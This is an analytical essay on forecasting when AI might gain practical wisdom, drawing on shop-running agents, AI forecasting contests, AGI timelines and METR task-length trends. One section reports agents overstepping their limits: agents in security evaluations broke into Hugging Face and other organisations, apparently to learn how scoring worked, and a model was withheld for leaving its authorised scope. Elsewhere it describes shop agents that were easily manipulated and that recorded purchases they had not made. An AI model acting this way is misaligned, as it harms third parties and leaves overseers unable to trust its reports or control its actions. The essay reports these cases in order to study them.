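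Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed that it was a good point and, after further discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It apparently understood how the discounts affected the business once somebody raised the matter, so a lack of causal knowledge does not explain the relapse very well. Poor memory may explain some of it. Anthropic also suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius was trying both to make a profit and to please customers, and only the customers were there to argue for what they wanted.

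For about a day, Claudius also wrote as if it were a person. It claimed it would deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know exactly what caused this. An agent that is wrong about what it can do will also wrongly predict the results of its promises.

### What tools and procedures changed

A second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers the following months. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius software to track customers, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The business also opened in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

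Anthropic counts procedures among the most effective changes. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before replying. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Much of this apparent improvement in foresight came from people at Anthropic, who had seen which mistake Claudius kept making and written a rule against it. An agent can follow such a rule without knowing why it works, as people can with the Fijian taboo on eating shark.

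Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, to set targets and stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it. Some nights the two agents ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, and points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots. Chang's proposed layer for supervising an agent's goals would face the same problem in practice if it used the same model as the agent.

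The agents running the shop also remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked their own installation into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

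It is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, while its employees were getting tired of haggling. This is another case of confounding, and Anthropic had no second shop running the old model with the new tools for comparison. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, which builds these systems, said he doubted humans could do much better at the vending business, though he added that the systems do best at simple operations (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Shortly before he spoke, about 25 journalists tested another of the company's agents. It rejected a forged letter of authorisation, so it was harder to trick than Claudius had been, but it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made.

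### A shop with staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna, which ran on Anthropic's models, had $100,000 and a company credit card, and its job was to make a profit. It chose the stock, interviewed about 20 applicants and picked the staff, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

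Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* summarises a New York Times report that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote in September that the original $100,000 was "down to $60,000", which suggests a smaller loss. The shop has not made a profit on either account, but that is weak evidence about Luna's judgement because many new shops lose money at first and this one's rent is $7,500 a month.

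Luna's treatment of its staff is better evidence. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and did nothing for months until Andon Labs told it to look for its own policies. Even then, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and suggested dismissal only after the lab asked it to think harder about whether the worker suited the job. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, after Luna had moved to the much stronger Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

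An agent built on a far more capable model had much the same fault as Claudius had a year earlier. This fits Chang's claim that greater capability does not by itself bring wisdom, but it fits equally well with the explanation that developers have kept training models to be agreeable.

Some of Luna's leniency may have been wise. A Chinese article, Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), reports that Luna and Mona, an agent that manages a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, approved all 26 of their employees' requests for leave. One employee asked for the next day off to attend a friend's graduation. Nobody could cover the shift, and she thought she had better work, but Luna insisted that she go, and the shop stayed closed for a day. A manager who cared only about profit would probably have refused, but many people would say that Luna chose well, since the shop has few customers and the friend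 would graduate only once. Luna also gave an employee who was saving for a car what they wanted by letting them work every day for a month, but this would have broken a local limit on consecutive working days, and people at the lab had to step in.

The plainest failures of foresight are Mona's. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. A current language model could very likely predict what happens to a whole egg in such an oven if asked directly. Mona's trouble was with particulars, in Aristotle's sense. It ordered eggs, as cafés generally do,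 without taking into account what was in this kitchen.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting contests measure foresight more directly than a shop's accounts do. Nobody knows the answers when the organisers write the questions, so a model cannot have read the answers in its training data, as it may have with CLadder.

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still placed its professional forecasters ahead of AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth,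 according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Superforecasters set a high standard, since a 2015 study described in the article found that they could predict events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

These results need some caution. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, explains that "parity" on ForecastBench means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable, so a difference too small for the data to reveal could still exist. The essay also compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. One season has a limited number of questions, and when many AI systems enter, one of them may finish high partly by luck. Stories about profits need the same caution. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million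 in seven months on a prediction market, but that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and people do not write articles about developers who lost their money.

The systems are usually ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a FutureSearch system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040, given that some philanthropists had just started a project to end them. Within two minutes the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, on the grounds that several unlikely things would all have to happen. For instance, more than 200 viruses cause colds, and people might not bother to use a daily nasal spray against a mild illness.

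Research of this kind may substitute for some of what people call judgement. Telling the Future holds that AI systems still generally have worse judgement than people, who have a feel for how things tend to go. But human forecasters often rely on that feel because they don't have time for a full analysis. An AI system can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If the essay is right, a machine can get a good deal of foresight without the experienced eye that Aristotle thought important.

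Developers have also found a way around slow feedback, which is one of the better reasons to expect wisdom to be hard to learn. They can give a system only the information that was available before some past event, ask for a forecast, and compare it with what happened. Then they can change the instructions, wipe the system's memory and repeat the test. People can't practise on the same event this way because they can't choose to forget the outcome. But the method doesn't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently, because no archive contains that.

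### Predicting an event and knowing what an action would cause

Someone can forecast well without knowing what any action would do. At the clinic that gave its drug mostly to the sickest patients, a forecaster could correctly predict from the records that the next patients to get the drug would recover less often than those who didn't get it. The forecast would score well in a contest, but a doctor who took it as advice would stop prescribing a drug that works.

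In a contest, the forecast also normally has no influence on the event, whereas the price a shopkeeper sets affects how much she sells. The philanthropists who want to end colds are also trying to change the outcome. If they know only that the chance of success is 7%, they can't tell whether their money makes any difference. If the chance would be 6% without them, their money adds one percentage point.

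Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, come closer to such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They were working on a new test.

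Even a perfect conditional forecast may not give the effect of an action, because of confounding. A forecaster may be right that the stock market is more likely to crash if the opposition wins the next election, but only because a recession would both help the opposition and bring the market down. The forecast would then give a voter worried about her savings no reason to vote against the opposition. The victories of September 2026 show that AI systems can foresee many events at least as well as skilled people, but because of confounding they are only indirect evidence about the foresight that the causal reading of wisdom requires.

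### Long tasks at an AI company

AI companies also use agents for their own research, where the agents' actions affect the outcome. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

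The figure covers successful tasks only. If 60 of 100 such tasks had succeeded, more than 30 of the successes would have involved human help, so a success rate that includes rescued tasks can overstate what agents do on their own. But an intervention might be anything from correcting a hopeless plan to answering a quick question, and junior researchers also need both. If the figure fell over time while the tasks stayed equally hard, that would suggest agents were getting better at noticing their own mistakes, a part of metacognition that tests with short questions hardly measure.

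### Agents outside their authorised limits

In 2026 developers disclosed several cases of agents doing things that nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope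 in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

One reading is that these agents were good at finding ways to reach a goal but bad at judging what they were allowed to do. Aristotle would call this cleverness. Breaking into a well-defended company requires a fairly accurate idea of what each step will lead to, so the agents had plenty of causal knowledge about computers. They lacked most employees' understanding that being told to do well in an exercise doesn't give them permission to interfere with other people's property.

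On the other reading, the fault lies in the agents' training and set-up. People had placed these agents in exercises that called for attacks, and in Anthropic's case had configured the exercises wrongly. An agent that has practised on artificial targets may treat a real one as part of the exercise. If developers reward only a score, they should expect a capable system to investigate how the scoring works. On this view, the incidents reflect how people built and tested the agents, and are little evidence of how hard wisdom is for machines.

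The second reading explains the misconfigured evaluations better than it explains GPT-6.1 Astra, whose failures to stay within its limits were serious enough for OpenAI to give up a planned release. A bad set-up also doesn't fully excuse the agents, because a human security tester who saw signs that the target was real would be expected to stop and ask. But the two readings are compatible, since faulty training may be what produces poor judgement about permission. They differ mainly in how hard the problem would be to fix. Developers can repair a badly configured exercise quickly, but nobody yet knows how to train a model to judge reliably what is permitted.

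The shop agents failed in almost the opposite way to the agents in the security evaluations, which pursued their goals further than anyone would have agreed to. Luna gave up its assigned goal whenever an employee asked for something. Both kinds of agent had trouble deciding how much weight to give a goal relative to other considerations, and better predictions would not have helped either much.

### Evidence without a second shop

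Field observation is valuable because it includes situations that test designers would be unlikely to think of, such as one involving onion contracts. The people involved also have something at stake, and some of them, such as customers who want a free metal cube, gain when the agent makes a mistake.

However, nobody gave a human manager the same shop, rent and $100,000, so we can't tell how much of the loss Luna caused. Often, as with the graduation, there is no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Failures are also more likely to reach the public than successes. The story of the 120 eggs spread widely, but nobody reports routine orders that are correct, and the companies that disclosed breaches did not list the times their agents followed the rules.

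Andon Labs made a partial comparison by replaying the dismissal with seven leading models, as News Anyway mentions. Every model faced the same facts in the replay, but the stakes were not real because no one would lose a job. A fair comparison with real stakes would require someone to open many shops and choose at random which ones got a human manager.

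## The dates proposed, and what would change them

No one seems to have published a dated forecast of artificial wisdom, or of machines that reason about causes as well as people do. Writers have mostly described the timing in phrases like "never" and "the foreseeable future". Anyone who wants a specific year has to take it from a forecast of something else or estimate it from measured progress.

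### Answers without a year

Ackoff gave the most definite answer. According to an encyclopedia article from ISKO, a society for the study of knowledge organisation, he wrote in 1989 that people would "never be able to assign to automata" the systems that generate wisdom. This follows from his argument that machines cannot judge ends, so a reader who rejects that argument learns nothing from him about timing. In the same essay, he estimates that the average human mind consists of 40% data, 30% information, 20% knowledge, 10% understanding and "virtually no wisdom". If he was right, a machine would need little wisdom to match the average person, but the article remarks that he seems to have had no basis for these figures.

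The philosopher Shannon Vallor was less absolute in *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, a 2016 workshop abstract. She called artificial phronesis "materially unrealizable for the foreseeable future". In her account, phronesis combines many human faculties, including moral perception, fitting emotion and imagination, and artificial agents had none of them. The closest approximation was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that was excellent at finding means to an end but had no grasp of anything outside the game. She still thought artificial phronesis could serve as a regulative ideal, a standard that designers use to criticise simpler approaches without expecting to reach it.

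A claim about the foreseeable future can go out of date quickly. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2017) wrote that AGI was "certainly not in our foreseeable future". Nine years later, Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that OpenAI's president, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, suggested people might look back on the model as the point when AGI was created. Outside evaluators dispute this, but the debate is now about whether AGI has arrived. Vallor's estimate has held up better, though this may be partly because there is no agreement on what would refute it.

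Around the time he published *The Book of Why* in 2018, Pearl predicted a "mini-revolution" in which machines would learn to reason about causes. He told Axios, for *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, that this would make machine learning less opaque and forgetful, and let machines answer questions such as what caused an accident. He gave no year, but he expected causal reasoning to come first, with AGI needing further abilities such as social intelligence, humour and perhaps fear of death.

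Jeste and colleagues give almost the reverse order. In 2020 they expected technological growth over "the next couple of decades" to lead to AGI, and cited a 2012 review of neural networks in support. They give no date for artificial wisdom, a further aim that they say will require a long collaboration between several fields. If wisdom is knowledge of cause and effect, machines would gain it before AGI in Pearl's order, whereas Jeste and colleagues expect it afterwards. But Pearl and Jeste and colleagues are mostly talking about different things, because Jeste and colleagues include compassion and emotional control in wisdom, and Pearl was not discussing wisdom at all.

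Another writer, Leong, thinks that wisdom might come first even on a broad definition. *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. Leong suggests that wisdom could also help produce more wisdom, because a wiser person or system is better at telling good advice from bad. Since the wisest people are not always the cleverest, he thinks this process might start with weaker models than an intelligence explosion would need. He concedes that intelligence is much easier to train, and that o1, an early reasoning model, made his suggestion less likely by showing how much models gain from extra computation. He gives no date and deliberately leaves the definition of wisdom open.

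The nearest thing to a dated forecast is a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* In November 2025, its 44 forecasters put the probability at 11%. Because the forecast is for a period after AGI, it gives a year only when combined with a date for AGI. It also concerns philosophical competence, which a machine could have without practical wisdom, as Thales did in Aristotle's account. The low figure suggests that these forecasters don't expect AGI to bring good philosophical judgement automatically, although it may also reflect how demanding the word "solved" is.

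### Forecasts of AGI

Most forecasts that give years are about AGI or something close to it. AI Impacts, a research group, asks machine learning researchers when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Timeline of AI timelines* reports that 738 researchers completed the 2022 survey and that the answer was about 2059, roughly eight years earlier than in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the date moved to 2047 when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023.

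The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a panel of experts and superforecasters in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, each with well over a thousand forecasters. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, revised its views in April 2026 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. LeCun and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, are more sceptical. Alliancy reported LeCun's view in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), and Karpathy gave his in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

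| Forecaster | What would have to arrive | Date or view |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
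| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test and several exam-like tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A harder Turing test, plus robotics, expert questions and programming | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coding, then automated AI research | Task lengths doubling every 4 to 4.5 months |
| LeCun | Human-level intelligence | No date; language models are "not a viable path" |
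| Karpathy | AGI | About a decade away |

The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Their median date of 2050 applies only if it does, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%.

None of these dates is a forecast of practical wisdom. Ånestrand compared the criteria that forecasting questions use for AGI, and lists a Turing test, a robotics task, and two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and APPS (programming problems). A system could pass all of these without having to decide whether a goal was worth pursuing. Every task is also short, so the system would not have to deal with the results of its decisions.

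Definitions based on occupations come closer. A doctor or manager in the top tenth of the profession needs to know what their treatments or instructions will cause, so a machine that met the institute's definition would know this too. On the causal reading, the institute's experts should therefore expect artificial wisdom within the professions by roughly the institute's date, and it could come much earlier. The definition is less informative about ends, since a machine could be better than nine in ten financial advisers and still serve a swindler. Chang makes the general point that defining AGI by capability does not by itself imply wisdom.

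LeCun expects the progress of language models to stop short of human-level intelligence, which would matter a great deal to anyone who estimates a date by extending that progress. But his view is about one method, and it doesn't imply a late date for wisdom if another works soon.

### Lengthening tasks

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, which measures how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to language models. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes. Horizons at 80% success are shorter, and matter more to someone who cannot check the work.

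GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached more than three and a half hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

By May 2026 the best models were near the limit of what the test could measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable, because the test had too few long tasks to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports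 that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Turning this into a date requires a target. Suppose it is a working year of 2,000 hours, starting from a week of 40 hours in November 2026. The length must grow 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 20 months and gives a date of July 2028. At the longer record's 196 days per doubling, it takes three years and gives late 2029. The choice of where to start the trend moves the date by about 16 months, even if the trend holds perfectly.

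It is harder to say what length of task would count as wisdom. A year-long software project needs planning, memory and the ability to recover from mistakes, which all help with foresight. But the eighty-six-year-old patient can make her decision in an afternoon, and taking a month would not make it a greater test of wisdom. The scale measures how much work a person would have to do, and much of the difficulty of a wise decision does not come from the amount of work.

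### Tests that models exhausted

Scores on individual tests have risen even faster. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a corrected version. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning to play unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score under the organisers' neutral conditions rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months.

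Such rises exaggerate how fast ability grows, because the problems in a test tend to be of similar difficulty. When a model is almost able to solve them, a modest improvement can raise its score from close to zero to close to 100%. The mathematics scores therefore gave little warning of the rise while they were near zero, and as they approached 100% they could not show how much further the models' ability went.

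A forecaster can infer little from a very low score on a new test about how long scores will stay low. Models that score zero on a test of judgement today may do well next year or remain at zero for a decade. Forecasters can begin to estimate the rate of progress only after the first successes.

The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 don't treat a full score as proof of AGI. Their reason, Live Science reports, is that the puzzles are closed and deterministic (the same move always has the same effect), unlike most real-world situations.

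### Whether judgement follows the same trend

In its November update, METR added tasks from AI research that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. In one task, models that could complete a week's worth of checkable work had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, the same models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

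Newsroom America gives the usual explanation, that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. If this is right, the trend in task lengths mainly measures progress on tasks that developers can score, and its rate is weak evidence about judgement.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks overstate progress even in ordinary research work, because their makers have to choose tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than real ones. His evidence is data from OpenAI and Google on what their staff get AI to do. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

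Naam's data are valuable because they come from real work, but people choose which jobs to give an agent, and they may try harder ones as it improves. Two tasks that would each take a person a day can differ greatly in how messy they are. If the staff handed over messier tasks in October than in June, measured progress would be slower than actual progress. Four months is also a short time for comparing growth rates. The data are a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do at work, but they don't establish a slower trend that could be used to predict a date for wisdom.

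Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI has a new benchmark of everyday tasks, such as budgeting, finding a flat and caring for a relative. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people and had about 100 users write tasks and rules for judging whether the AI had completed them. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%. GPT-6 Astra, nine months later, scored 80%. The share of marks missed more than halved, on tasks that, unlike mathematics problems, have no single right answer.

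OpenAI required the users who proposed tasks to show that they knew what a good answer looks like. For example, a user who proposed a financial planning task needed several years' experience of working with an adviser. The benchmark therefore covers cases in which people broadly know what to do, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes, and leaves out decisions on which experienced people are unsure. OpenAI also designed the test and reported the results, so an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

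OpenAI makes a similar claim about an agent's respect for its limits, which depends on judging what it is allowed to do. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The fall to zero was a poor guide to how the next model would behave. That model, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed to stay reliably within its scope in OpenAI's internal tests, and the company withheld it. Either the newer model was worse or the internal tests covered situations that the earlier test did not.

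There is also a philosophical argument that skill at questions with checkable answers should carry over to questions without them. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that people know many things they cannot directly verify, such as that stars continue to exist after moving beyond the visible universe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. People presumably learned to reason well on questions where they could discover their mistakes, then used the same reasoning on questions where they could not. A model might do the same after training on problems with checkable answers. The essay adds that philosophy could advance quickly if models become good at it, since it depends less on slow experiments than the empirical sciences do.

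The argument shows that direct feedback is not needed on every kind of question. But people who are excellent at mathematics are not always wise, so some skills carry over much less than others. The results of METR's philosophical task suggest that skills carry over incompletely in models too. For practical wisdom, the advantage of speed largely disappears, because a model can analyze a family's quarrel in seconds, but feedback on whether its advice helped still takes time to arrive.

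AI might also speed up its own development, in which case even a correct trend would give too late a date. Earlier in November, METR published a study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. As the blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. The public version of the study leaves out the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that last claim.

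The two METR publications are consistent if people at Anthropic are supplying the judgement while AI does more and more of the rest. Research could then continue to speed up for some time even with models that are still poor at choosing what to investigate, but it would slow down if human judgement became scarce. A forecaster who expects judgement to stay scarce should therefore be cautious about projecting the acceleration very far ahead. Projecting it that far assumes that models will either acquire judgement or not need it.

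### The record of expert opinion

Asking experts avoids having to choose a trend, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Asking when a machine will give wise advice and asking when a machine will be wise could easily produce a gap as wide.

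Experts have no proven advantage over other informed people at predicting when AI will progress. Some forecasts have been much too late. The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* was about the original ARC test, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The median forecast was July 2026, with a one-in-four chance of it happening before the end of June 2025. It happened in December 2024. Only four people had made forecasts, so this is weak evidence about crowds of forecasters, but it shows that an event can come earlier than a range that seemed generous.

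The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts a better-known disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. AI has since matched the best forecasters on the institute's own benchmark, so Cowen was right, at least on that measure. This is the most relevant precedent available because foresight is part of practical wisdom, although forecasting contests leave out the effects of the forecaster's own actions.

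Naam's comparison of the AI 2027 scenario with OpenAI's data suggests that forecasts have also overestimated the speed of progress. Other forecasts can't be judged yet. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that in 2022 Elon Musk expected AGI by 2029, and that the scientist Gary Marcus challenged him to a bet of $100,000. Bets discourage people from saying things they don't believe, but they require an agreed test of who has won, and nobody has such a test for wisdom.

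### How a result should change a belief

Someone without a good trend or a reliable body of experts can still hold an estimate and revise it sensibly. In an example where all the numbers are invented, a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that more training of the present kind will be enough to close the gap between machines and people in practical judgement. Researchers then publish a new test. She gives models an 80% chance of passing if more training is enough and a 20% chance if it isn't, and they pass.

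Out of 100 such situations, training is enough in 30, and the models pass in 24 of those. In the other 70 they pass in 14. That makes 38 passes, and training is enough in 24 of them:

24 ÷ (24 + 14) = 63%

Her belief should therefore rise from 30% to 63%. If the models had failed, it should have dropped to about 10%, because training is enough in only 6 of the 62 cases where they fail.

How much a pass should change her belief depends on how often models pass for the wrong reason. Suppose the test has shortcuts like those in CLadder, so models would pass with probability 60% even if more training were not enough. A pass would then raise her belief only from 30% to 36%. With good tests, a second pass would raise it from 63% to 87%, but only if the two tests could not share a flaw. If models could pass both by spotting the same pattern, the second result would barely change her belief.

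To get a date, she must say what she expects in each case. Perhaps she thinks artificial wisdom has a 70% chance of arriving by 2032 if more training is enough, and a 10% chance otherwise. Before the test, her overall estimate was 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28%. After a pass it is 48%, and after a failure it would be 16%. People who disagree about the date can compare these numbers to find out whether they disagree about the training, what the test measures, or how long the work will take.

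### A question that events could settle

A forecast needs a question whose answer people would accept even if they define wisdom differently. One possible question is whether, in a trial that starts before the end of 2032, an AI system will do at least as well as experienced people both at finding out the effects of actions in unfamiliar systems and at advising on real decisions.

The first half of the trial would use causal worlds that the organisers create after the developers have finished training the system. These could follow the design of ACED-REPAIR, but effects should take time to appear, a few actions should carry a small risk of disaster, and many worlds should have two separate causes, since agents almost always failed at those. Experienced engineers would get the same worlds and the same number of experiments as the AI.

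The other half needs decisions with real consequences, but none that anyone would regret for life. Suppose 800 small-business owners each face a decision such as moving, hiring someone or dropping a product. The organisers assign each owner at random to get advice from either the AI or an experienced mentor. Before hearing any advice, the owner writes down what would count as a good result, such as a higher profit or more evenings at home. A year later, an interviewer who doesn't know which adviser the owner had finds out whether it happened. With 400 owners in each group, chance alone could easily shift the difference between the groups by up to seven percentage points, so the organisers must say in advance how large a difference they will ignore.

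This would show whether the advice worked but not whether the adviser knew why. Both advisers should also predict, in writing, what would follow from each option. Some owners will have no preference between two options and may agree to let a coin decide. The organisers can then compare the predictions with what happened to the owners who took each option. This tests whether the advisers know an action's effect, because the coin prevents the confounding that would occur if more ambitious owners tended to choose the same option.

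Judging ends is the hardest part to score. An owner may want something foolish, and a wise adviser might say so. Counting only owners' initial written goals would penalise an adviser who persuaded someone to adopt a better one, while counting only satisfaction at the end would reward an adviser who talked people into wanting less. The organisers could record both, and also ask the owners' employees and families how the decision had affected them, which would make it harder for an adviser to score well by helping an owner cheat. People could still disagree about how much weight to give each measure, but they would have published results to work from.

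The conditions of a trial need as much care as the tasks. *Hurtling through 2026*, an essay that tracks predictions about AI, discusses one about whether AI could learn the card game Slay the Spire as well as a top human player, given a similar amount of practice and ordinary software. Agents in one project won six of ten games at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even with software built for the game. The essay judges that the prediction still stands. If the prediction had not specified the software and the practice time, people could have argued about the result indefinitely. Another task in the essay is organising a children's birthday party for about 20 guests, including finding a date and writing the invitation. That is a good model for the easy end of such a trial, since a bad plan has obvious consequences and none of them is serious.

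Because scoring is delayed and developers now replace their best models every few months, the organisers would finish scoring a system long after its successors had come out. The question is therefore about when the trial starts, and people would learn the answer at least a year later.

Several results could change a date before anyone runs the full trial. If agents began to repair worlds with two separate causes, without a procedure written by people, the date for foresight should move earlier, but the date for judging ends should hardly change. The date for judging ends should move earlier if METR's staff began to find AI-designed evaluations useful, since designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring. If task lengths kept doubling for another two years while scores on designing evaluations stayed at zero, that would be a strong reason to move the date for judging ends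 later and to stop using METR's main trend to estimate it. If owners in a trial did worse with the AI's advice even though its predictions were accurate, that would move the date for artificial wisdom later without changing the date for causal knowledge. If the experienced mentors turned out to do little better than chance, machines might match human wisdom sooner than most people expect.

Some evidence is due soon from a contest with $11,000 in prizes, run by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley and described in *AI philosophy competition*. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. A commenter on the announcement predicts that the winning methods will patch faults that AI companies would soon have fixed anyway, rather than improve models' philosophy in general ways that will still matter in five years. If he is right, ordinary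 progress may be enough to remove the faults, which would be a small reason to propose an earlier date.
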